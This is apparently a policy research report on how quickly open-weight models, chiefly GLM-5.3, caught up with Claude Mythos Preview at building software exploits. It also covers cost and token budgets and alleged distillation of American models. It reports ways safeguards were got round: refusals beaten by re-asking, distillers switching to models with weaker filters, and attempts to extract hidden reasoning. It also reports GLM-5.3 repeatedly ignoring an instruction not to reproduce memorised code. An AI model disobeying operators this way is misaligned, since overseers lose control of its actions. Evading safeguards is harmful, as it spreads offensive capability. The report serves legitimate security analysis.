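A public test like this one probably favours rivals, because their models usually finish training after the closed models they match, when more information about the same flaws is online. Lee and Brumley also published the full records of the public models' runs, which later developers could include in their training data. In a related kind of test, the security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that code the model had memorised in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular had also seen closed models use memorised code, so the effect on the lag depends on which model has memorised more.

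### Models that give up early

Other features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated them because it did not adapt its prompts and tools to each model. The underestimate can be large for exploit development.

Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran two open-weight models on ExploitBench with up to 2,000 turns instead of 300. Under the ordinary rules, the extra turns barely helped because the models ended more than nine in ten runs early, for instance by declaring that they could get no further. When the researchers prompted the models to continue and gave them summaries of their earlier work, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average rose from 3.1 flags per flaw to 4.9, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro's rose from 3.0 to 5.4.

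An improved way of managing the summaries, tested on the 21 flaws for which Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution, helped further. MiMo's score, combining three runs per flaw, rose from 32.4% under the ordinary rules to 67.0%. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws. MiMo also achieved arbitrary code execution on five of the 21, up from none under the ordinary rules.

At least one model was known to be able to exploit these flaws, and DeepSeek gained only half as much from continuing on the other 20. MiMo also had far more turns than GPT-5.5, which would probably have improved with 2,000 turns too. But MiMo's runs cost about $15 each, while Lee and Brumley's comparable runs with GPT-5.5 averaged $67 across the whole benchmark. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore get more out of MiMo, even if it is weaker per turn.

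Giving every model the same encouragement does not make the comparison fair either. When Lee and Brumley prompted models mid-run to keep going or submit what they had, GPT-5.5 gained control of memory inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 did so on three instead of none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. CAISI's version of the benchmark includes these prompts, so its scores partly reflect how well each model responds to them.

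### Token limits

AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that newer models gain more from a larger token budget. Frontier models could complete two-hour tasks 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14-hour tasks at the same rate with 50 million. Progress at the frontier over the past year was also about 60% faster when measured with the larger budget.

Low token limits therefore understate the score gap between the newest closed models and other models, but they don't necessarily change the lag. When UK AISI repeated its comparison with 50 million tokens per task and all 96 tasks, the open-weight models still matched the same closed models. A larger budget raises the scores of both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6.

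A more serious limit is that only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with 2.5 million tokens, and that GPT-5.5 did the same on five. If an open-weight model does as well as Mythos Preview, these tasks will not show whether it has only just caught up or is well ahead.

The range requires far more tokens. No model solved it with fewer than 30 million, and Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million.

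### What the attacks cost

UK AISI's cost comparison is based on developers' advertised prices. It used other providers for the open-weight models, so its actual costs may have differed.

| Models compared | Range run of 100 million tokens | Task that both always solve |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 | $15.17 and $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | $85 and $1.19 | $12.50 and $0.28 |

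A cheaper model can use more tokens for the same money. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might go from 5% with two million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. GLM-5.2 could use 1.8 times as many tokens for the price of an Opus run. That is less than one doubling, so at that rate it would gain less than five points.

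V4 Pro could use about 70 times as many tokens, or six doublings, which would add about 30 points if the gains continued. They may well not, because weaker models tend to stop improving sooner. Even with the full 100 million tokens on the range, V4 Pro did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5. Its low price most helps an attacker who wants to repeat something the model can already do, such as attacking many poorly protected targets.

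Repeated attempts can also make up for unreliability. If K3's true success rate on the range were one in ten, seven independent attempts would give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 22 would give a 90% chance. An attacker developing an exploit can make those attempts in private on a copy of the software, but on somebody else's network, each failed attempt risks alerting the defenders.

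### Defenders and safeguards

Nobody monitors the simulated network in "The Last Ones", it has no defensive software, and models are not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. The designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. UK AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's one success that it can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given access. AISI also said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems.

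It is unclear how defenders would change the lag, since they would make the range harder for closed models too. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 on short tasks but fell behind in a long attack. If avoiding detection and recovering from setbacks depend on the same abilities as a long attack, the lag could be longer against a defended network than on the range. The institute plans to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses, which would let it test this.

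The joint test, like CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, ran the American models without their outer safeguards, such as the separate filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI left in place the refusals that developers train into the models. This is a sensible way to compare what two countries' models can do, because a government working with its own AI companies could ask them to remove the filters. But it overstates the advantage of the closed models available to ordinary customers.

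A criminal would have to get past those filters to use a public closed model, but not an open-weight one. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused to continue on ten ExploitBench tasks, each up to 300 messages long. V4 Pro refused some of UK AISI's short tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

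## One capability traced from Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

Lags averaged over many tasks do not show how quickly any one ability spreads. Building complete exploits without human help is a good ability to follow because it appeared suddenly, it led Anthropic to restrict a model, and several organisations later tested whether an open-weight model could build such exploits too.

### What Anthropic showed in April

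On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described their tests in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test its guesses, and reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with a demonstration exploit. Another copy of the model then judged whether the bug was real and important.

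Earlier models could find flaws this way, but they could rarely exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and in several hundred attempts it turned them into working exploits twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic also tests its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and grades the worst crash they cause from 1 to 5, where 5 means full control over what the program does next. Opus 4.6 got past level 2 once, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

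In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say they were most worried by the model's combination of two skills. It could turn a flaw into a primitive (a small, dependable ability, such as reading a chosen piece of memory), and it could join primitives into a complete attack. One of its browser exploits chained four flaws and escaped both the browser's protective sandbox and the operating system's. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart, but could not build a working exploit for it.

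Anthropic was describing its own product, and it could publish few details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. It released cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that outsiders could later check that it already had them. Many of the flaws were zero-days, which greatly strengthened the evidence because the model could not have memorised flaws that nobody knew about.

Opus 4.6 had already managed this twice before April, so a count from the first success would start with Opus 4.6 or an even older model. The counts below start from Mythos Preview because it is the first model known to succeed often enough to be much use to an attacker.

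### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, for defensive work. It wanted them to start securing the most important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had not required the restriction.

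Glasswing's value therefore depended on how long the lag lasted. Its participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Fixing the vulnerabilities takes longer than finding them, because human experts check the most severe findings before Anthropic passes them on, and maintainers then have to write and distribute a patch. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details.

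A flaw reported on 7 April would reach that limit on 20 August, eight days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights. Flaws reported after 15 April would reach it after the release. Many maintainers will have finished sooner, and an attacker with GLM-5.3 would still have to rediscover the flaw. But a lag of four or five months is about as long as the disclosure process, which leaves little time for slow patches or for flaws found later in the programme.

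### Counting the days

Anthropic gave its staff the first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether it was safe to use on internal systems. That is the earliest reasonable starting date, and perhaps slightly too early. The version was weaker than the one partners received, and Carlini and colleagues say their findings took about a month's work.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported a tiered programme in which selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted partners, which puts the release at about 28 August. Blanco (2026) notes in the blog post *GLM-5.3* that the weights had been public for more than a month by 6 October, so the release was at most nine days after 28 August.

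| Start | Days to announcement (14 August) | Days to planned release of weights (28 August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview in internal use, 24 February | 171 | 185 |
| Mythos Preview announced for partners, 7 April | 129 | 143 |

The 129-day gap is between two releases of the same kind, since on both dates the developer was offering its model to chosen partners. The 143-day gap runs from the first of those dates to the day the capability became available to anyone with suitable hardware, so it is the best measure of how long Glasswing's head start over criminals lasted.

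A government that can use its companies' private models would care most about the time between the two developers' first internal use. Z.ai has not said when this was for GLM-5.3, but its releases narrow the range. It built GLM-5.3 by further training the same base model it used for GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June and was far worse at exploits. If Z.ai had no much better private model at that point, it gained the ability between 16 June and 14 August, which is 112 to 171 days after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview.

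### How close GLM-5.3 came

Three organisations have scored GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, the test based on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Z.ai published its score in the model card, *GLM-5.3*. The other two scores appear in 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a news report on tests by Japan's AI Safety Institute.

| Tester | How it counted attempts | GLM-5.3's score |
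|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, August | Everything achieved in three attempts per flaw | 54.4% |
| CAISI, 17 September | Best of three attempts per flaw | About 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute, 30 October | Normally one attempt per flaw | 52.1% |

CAISI had earlier put Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Allowing for the different ways of counting, GLM-5.3 was at about the same level.

Z.ai had the most obvious reason to report a high score because it sells the model. Baptista and Chen report that it presented the launch as a challenge to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. CAISI belongs to a government that wants to keep the American lead, which could tempt it to play down a Chinese model or exaggerate the threat. The Japanese institute is part of a public agency and has no model to sell. On 2 October it had reported that advanced exploit-writing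 had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent, and it had to revise that conclusion four weeks later because of its new result. Z.ai's figure lies between the two government ones, so the company probably did not inflate it much.

The Japanese institute's first test did not show the improvement. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, averaged 2.80. The testers found from the logs that on 32 of the 41 flaws, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades exploits. They then changed three settings in the harness, the software that passes tasks and tool results to the model. These settings controlled whether the harness sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, kept that reasoning in the model's working text, and explicitly turned on the model's reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Because the institute changed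 all three settings at once, it cannot tell which of them raised the scores.

An assessor who stopped after the first run would have concluded that open-weight models were falling further behind. This is a good reason to treat a low score for an unfamiliar model as provisional, especially when an attacker can keep adjusting the set-up.

With the new settings, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws and control over the next instruction on an eighth. GLM-5.2 had reached neither level on any flaw, and Claude Opus 4.8 had reached one of these levels on a single flaw. The Opus figure is a reference value, and the institute did not report retesting Opus with the new settings. Running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each flaw on which it achieved arbitrary code execution.

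Seven is fewer than the 18 flaws on which Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution in Lee and Brumley's tests, but Mythos Preview had three attempts at each flaw. If it had succeeded on different flaws each time, it could have reached 18 with only six successes per round, so the two counts do not show which model is more reliable.

Anthropic's own comparison is more direct. Blanco reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 exploits in 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%). A difference of six could easily be chance. (The test was probably ten attempts at each of the 41 ExploitBench flaws.) Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, reads the results the same way.

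Anthropic competes with Z.ai and campaigns for tighter export controls, and a dangerous Chinese model supports its case. But it also had to concede that a free model now came close to the one it had withheld in April, an unwelcome admission for any company. Its commercial interest is clearer in the part about safeguards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, and report that the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai had said that it added screening of risky requests, monitoring, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

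### What the tests leave out

The ExploitBench results cover only part of what Anthropic showed in April. Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws and then exploited them, whereas ExploitBench starts from known flaws. Japan's institute warns that GLM-5.3's training data may have included analyses of them, fixes or even exploits. The institute also tested the JavaScript engine without the further protections that surround it in a real browser. Mythos Preview had broken through those protections by chaining four flaws.

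The least certain part of GLM-5.3's match with Claude Mythos Preview is finding flaws. Z.ai's evidence for it is GLM-5.3's 84.5% on CyberGym, the highest score in Z.ai's table. But that benchmark hardly separates the models any more, since all eight in the table scored between 77% and 85%, including GLM-5.2, which is far weaker at exploits. CyberGym also uses known flaws, and even in Irregular's test, which used planted flaws, memorised code had helped GLM-5.3 in most of the successful runs examined.

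GLM-5.3 trails the newest closed models by more on ExploitGym, another exploit-building test reported in the model card. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293. The scores are harder to compare because Z.ai adjusted the time limit for how quickly each model produces text. GLM-5.3 gets nearly three times as many tokens per hour as Kimi K3, so some of its lead over K3 (130 tasks to 70) comes from speed. Speed does not explain the whole lead, because GLM-5.3 still solved 105 tasks in two hours, enough time to write roughly as many tokens as K3 could in six.

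GLM-5.3 is weaker at long operations. Irregular gave it 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, each requiring a chain of dependent steps through a simulated network, and it completed three at least once. It used a foothold in one application to reach internal services, opened alternative routes and repaired its scripts when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular is an AI security company, so it has some interest in results that make its services look necessary, but completing three of 13 scenarios does not look like an exaggerated result.

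According to Pogorelec, Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 had only reached the start of that progression, its lag in long attacks was 260 days, or about eight and a half months, counting from GPT-5.2's release on 11 December to 28 August. The lag was shorter if GLM-5.3 had got further. Its lag in building exploits from known flaws was less than five months.

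A completed scenario may also have taken several tries, which would be risky on a real network. In separate tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to write out code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. This suggests that operators cannot count on GLM-5.3 to obey if they tell it to leave certain machines alone or wait for permission, though the cheating does not cast direct doubt on the three completed scenarios.

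### Reaching April's level while the frontier moves

By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Mythos Preview was no longer the best model. On 9 June, Anthropic had released its successor, Claude Mythos 5, to trusted partners, and a safeguarded version, Claude Fable 5, for general use. In Z.ai's ExploitBench results, Fable 5 scored 78.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%, both more than 20 points above GLM-5.3.

Matching a fixed level of ability is therefore different from closing the gap to the leader. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 roughly matched the fixed level and narrowed the gap. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model on the test in July, had been about 46 points behind Fable 5, while GLM-5.3 was about 24 points behind.

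GLM-5.3 compares less well on broader measures. On Epoch AI's cyber index, it was still five points below Mythos Preview, so it had not yet matched Mythos Preview's overall score. The 143 days are how long China took to match Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws, not in general.

Different achievements matter to different parties. A hospital with old, unpatched software is in danger once criminals can download a model able to break into it. A better model in an American laboratory does not help the hospital unless somebody uses it to fix that software. Two states competing for the same well-defended targets care more about the gap between their best models. A state whose rival has just reached April's level can still have an advantage if its newer model finds flaws that the rival's model cannot.

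In July, UK AISI had left open whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps of April. GLM-5.3 soon repeated much of the jump for exploits of known flaws. The delay was 143 days, or about four and three-quarter months, towards the short end of the institute's range of four to seven months. The change was abrupt, as it had been for closed models. Only a month before GLM-5.3's announcement, the best open-weight model had been Kimi K3, which never achieved arbitrary code execution on the test.

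The institute was right to be cautious, and the same caution applies to the next jump, because this one case fits two explanations. A capable rival may need about five months to reproduce almost anything that closed models learn to do. Or this skill may have been unusually easy to copy, because a program can check whether an exploit works and Z.ai let its model practise on such tasks. In that case, a skill that is harder to check, such as staying hidden in a defended network for weeks, might take much longer to copy.

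Analysts can also measure this case only because a rival caught up. An average of completed catch-ups leaves out every ability that rivals have not yet matched, including those that take longest. GLM-5.3's weights came out 80 days after the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the model had not reached Fable 5's score on ExploitBench. A fair estimate of the typical lag has to count this unfinished catch-up as taking at least 80 days.

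## Distillation and what it can transfer

Z.ai built GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on the same base model, two months apart, and only GLM-5.3 could write complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Distillation is one way to improve a model that quickly. The developer trains the model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). American companies and officials say Chinese developers have done this on a huge scale. How much of the short lag distillation could explain depends on what a student can learn from the outputs that outsiders can see.

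### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software then picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. A developer that distils its own model has all these numbers and can train the student to reproduce them. Call the text so far c, the teacher's probability for token v after that text p(v | c), and the student's q(v | c). Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this case is

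L(probabilities) = Σ p(v | c) × ln[ p(v | c) / q(v | c) ],

summed over all tokens v and all positions in the text. It is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss at that position is 0.09.

An outside customer normally gets only the text. If y is the token that the teacher actually wrote, the customer can train the student to make y more likely by reducing

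L(text) = −Σ ln q(y | c),

summed over positions. In the example, this loss is 0.92 when the teacher happens to write the first or second token and 1.61 when it writes the third. Over many samples it averages 0.99, which is the 0.09 from before plus 0.90 for the teacher's own randomness. No amount of training can remove that second part, so both losses lead to the same student if there is enough text.

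If the teacher gives a possible next token a 10% probability, estimating that figure to within about one percentage point takes some 900 samples that all start from the same text. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities would get it directly. Long texts rarely repeat, so in practice the student has to generalise from similar passages. This is probably one reason distillation campaigns run to millions of requests.

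The most useful text for teaching hacking is a transcript of an agent at work, with the commands it issued, their output and what it tried next. The student needs to learn to write the commands, not to imitate the tools' output, so the loss has the same form as L(text) but sums over only the tokens that the teacher wrote.

A student model trained on a teacher's transcripts sees only situations that the teacher reached. If it makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it has little guidance on how to recover. A student that made an unrecoverable mistake at 2% of steps would finish 90% of five-step tasks but only 52% of 32-step tasks. Distillation from transcripts could therefore produce a model that is strong on short tasks and weak in long attacks. GLM-5.2 showed this pattern in UK AISI's tests, although the pattern may have had other causes.

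Developers can work around this. The teacher can grade the student's own attempts, which gives the student feedback on its mistakes. DeepSeek used Claude this way to score answers for reinforcement learning, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). A developer can also discard the teacher's failed transcripts and train the student only on the successes. A teacher that solves a puzzle one time in ten has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, and a student trained only on the successes can end up more reliable than its teacher.

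### What a customer does not see

Developers of closed models usually withhold the full reasoning as well as the probabilities. Recent models reason at length before they answer, and this reasoning includes the dead ends and corrections that would help a student most. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) explains that Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training. A student can learn the conclusions from a summary but has to fill in the missing steps itself. One developer made more than 12,000 test requests to see whether it could still get the full reasoning, and some worked, though most failed.

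If a filter blocks every request for an exploit, the distillation data contains no exploits, and the training loss does not depend on how the student would respond to such requests. Any skill the student has in writing exploits must then come from other training data or from related skills, such as reading code and finding ordinary bugs.

### The disclosures of 2026

The first reported signs of distillation date from 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks. Google counted 100,000 queries to its Gemini model in one of them, according to Lawfare. OpenAI sent a memo that month to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and Yusuf Mahmood cited it in written testimony to the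 committee in April.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly. Anthropic's September report covers campaigns by seven Chinese companies, and its counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek are much larger than in February.

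| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | At least 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | At least 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
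| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – | – |

All of these numbers are allegations by Anthropic, which drew them from its own records and uses them to argue for tighter export controls. Outsiders cannot inspect those records. Anthropic does say that it attributed each campaign with high confidence, and that in some of the February cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

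Even if the counts are right, they may overstate how much text went into training. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of the exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected. It also says Moonshot passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but Anthropic does not say how many.

Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had switched nearly half of its traffic to that model. A developer with such a system in place can start copying a new model almost as soon as it is publicly released. Its lag behind that model consists mainly of the time it takes to collect the data, train on it and prepare the result for release.

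### The accusation about Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3's service opened, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) notes that he presented no evidence that K3's training had included Fable's outputs. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) quotes him defending the legitimate use of distillation to make smaller, more efficient models, but condemning large-scale covert campaigns to copy proprietary technology.

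*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI experts objected to the claims, saying that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". Xian was counting from 1 July, but Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before K3's service opened.

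Neither interval looks long enough to build a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from scratch, but Moonshot could have finished most of K3 beforehand and used Fable's outputs only in the last stage of training. Researchers disagreed about whether the timing allowed this.

In September the US government repeated the charge more formally, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that named six Chinese companies. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used data from Fable 5 to train K3, and that Z.ai took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but presented no direct evidence that it had directed them.

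Moonshot's alleged use of Fable is less well supported than its use of Claude in general. In its report from the same month, Anthropic says that Moonshot sent the vast majority of the forwarded requests to Opus models. It also says that only one of the misuse cases in the report, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and this seems to be Z.ai's attempt to distil Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic did not publish.

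China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Much of this reply defends distillation without disputing that Chinese companies use it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman called the advisory an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

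Chinese developers have probably trained on the outputs of American models, including Claude, but how much this training improved their models is far less certain. The clearest test would be to compare K3 with a version trained without those outputs, which only Moonshot could make.

### Do safety filters keep out exploit skill?

The Decoder suggests that K3 was weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. This explanation depends on Anthropic's filters, which block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits. A model distilled from them should then lag slightly in general ability and much further in exploit development.

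K3 fits the prediction, but less clearly when the gap is measured in time rather than scores. When its service opened, K3 was 84 days behind in general ability, counting from GPT-5.5's release, and at least 100 days behind on ExploitBench. Because the second figure is a lower bound, the difference between the two lags could be just a few weeks or much larger.

Another limitation is that UK AISI and CAISI estimated K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, and all 41 of its tasks involve the same JavaScript engine. K3's hosting arrangements limited what they could run, and they gave its estimate a wider margin of error than other models' estimates. K3 came much closer to the spring's closed models on the simulated network. The filters may have removed exploit writing in particular, while ordinary agent transcripts taught K3 many of the skills for moving through a network. But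 the difference could just as well be because Moonshot had not trained K3 much on browser flaws.

Other models from the same companies fit the filter explanation less well. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about four months behind in cyber capability and six months behind overall, the reverse of what the explanation predicts for a model distilled from Claude. However, Z.ai may have collected most of its Claude data too late for GLM-5.2, in which case this comparison doesn't test the explanation. Moonshot's next model is stronger evidence against it. On the company's test of exploiting real flaws, the version of K3.1 Pro trained without cuts to its hacking skills solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, only about three months later. If a lack of exploits in the training data had held K3 back, Moonshot soon found a way to make up for it.

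Experiments with smaller models help show what transcripts can teach. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), Zhuo, Wang and colleagues used a language model to turn published solutions to capture-the-flag puzzles into simulated agent transcripts. Training on these raised other models' success rates by up to 13.1 percentage points on puzzle benchmarks. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), Zhuo and colleagues used runnable puzzles so they could check each solution. Training on only 486 successful transcripts raised success rates by up to 11.6 points. The puzzles are much easier than exploiting a modern browser, so gains of this size may not carry over to that task. But if a few hundred good transcripts can help this much, a filter has to block nearly all of them to keep the skill from spreading.

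Blocking harmful answers may not stop distillation from transferring dangerous capabilities. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model only on harmless answers from a safeguarded closed model. This closed about 40% of the gap between the open model and an unrestricted closed one on dangerous chemistry tasks. Training directly on harmful material worked better, so the safeguards did make a difference. Anthropic reports from its own unpublished research that distillation can help a student model gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking, even when the training text contains little about either.

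The 40% figure can't be assumed to apply to exploits, because Kaunismaa and colleagues judged written instructions, mainly by having a language model compare them with other answers, whereas an exploit has to work against a real program. Their result still suggests that filters slow the transfer of a skill but don't fully prevent it.

### How Z.ai got round the filters on Fable

In Anthropic's account of how Z.ai prepared GLM-5.3, the filters on Fable worked. The model looks at first like the strongest evidence against the filter explanation because it came out six weeks after K3's service opened and did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

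Z.ai's researchers built capture-the-flag puzzles from public records of software flaws and tried to use Fable's hacking skills. Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results, and the researchers eventually switched to the best model of another American company, which Anthropic does not name. They used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

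This account flatters Anthropic's newest model at the expense of a competitor's, which is a reason for some caution. But Anthropic also admits that one of its own older models was easier to use, though it had no commercial reason to. If the account is right, filters can keep exploit skill out of the data a rival gets from one model, but the rival will go to another. So strengthening the safeguards on the newest model achieves little while older or competing models with similar skills remain open to anyone.

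Distillation probably does not explain all of GLM-5.3's ability. The advisory names GPT-5.5 as one of Z.ai's sources, but GPT-5.5 scored well below GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, even with its outer filters off. If GPT-5.5 was the main teacher, GLM-5.3 may have surpassed it because Z.ai kept only the successful solutions or also trained GLM-5.3 with reinforcement learning on puzzles. If the main teacher was a stronger model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, distillation could explain more of GLM-5.3's ability.

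### What restricting access can buy

Distillation trains a model on another model's outputs, so a rival cannot distil a model that only its developer can query. The rival has to develop the skill itself, learn from a weaker model or steal the weights. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are available only to approved users.

A simple model gives the most that such a restriction can add to the lag. Let R be the number of days that a developer keeps a new capability from the public, and K the number of days a rival needs to copy it once it can query the model. Let I be the number of days, counted from the same start as R, that the rival would need without copying it. The rival takes whichever route is faster, so

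lag = the smaller of I and R + K.

Suppose that copying takes 80 days and the rival would need 200 days on its own. Keeping the model private for 60 days extends the lag from 80 days to 140. Keeping it private for 180 days extends the lag only to 200, because the rival would match the model on its own before it could finish copying. If the rival needed just 100 days on its own, even the 60-day restriction would add only 20 days.

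The planned release of GLM-5.3's weights comes 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public 63 days into that period, leaving 80 days in which Z.ai could have distilled it. The wait for Fable may have added little or nothing to the total, because Anthropic says that Z.ai failed to get what it wanted from the model. Z.ai could also query GPT-5.5, a weaker but still useful teacher, from 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement.

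A company therefore controls R only while no other company has the capability. Once a second company offers the public a similar model with weaker safeguards, the first company's restriction no longer delays anyone who can use that model. A government that wanted a longer lag would have to get every leading developer to restrict the same skills at about the same time.

Developers that don't withhold a model can still summarise the reasoning it shows, filter requests, check customers' identities and ban suspicious accounts. These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, which raises K. The joint advisory also recommends giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. The Next Web points out that customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers too, with no way of knowing. None of these measures recovers text that has already left the developer's servers.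 For example, Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The White House hopes that limiting distillation will do more than delay rivals. In an April memo, Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, as companies get better at detecting and limiting distillation (described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). This is plausible for a company that relies on American models for most of its training data, but less so for one that has used them to learn how to produce its own puzzles, graders and training methods, because it keeps those when it loses access.

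Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds that Chinese institutions already use distilled models, or propose to use them, for military and cyber operations. Limits on access could therefore slow the Chinese state as well as criminals, but only for skills that Chinese developers cannot soon teach their models themselves. Solving hacking puzzles is among the easier skills to teach when a program can check the answers.

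## Catching up through post-training, better tooling and chips

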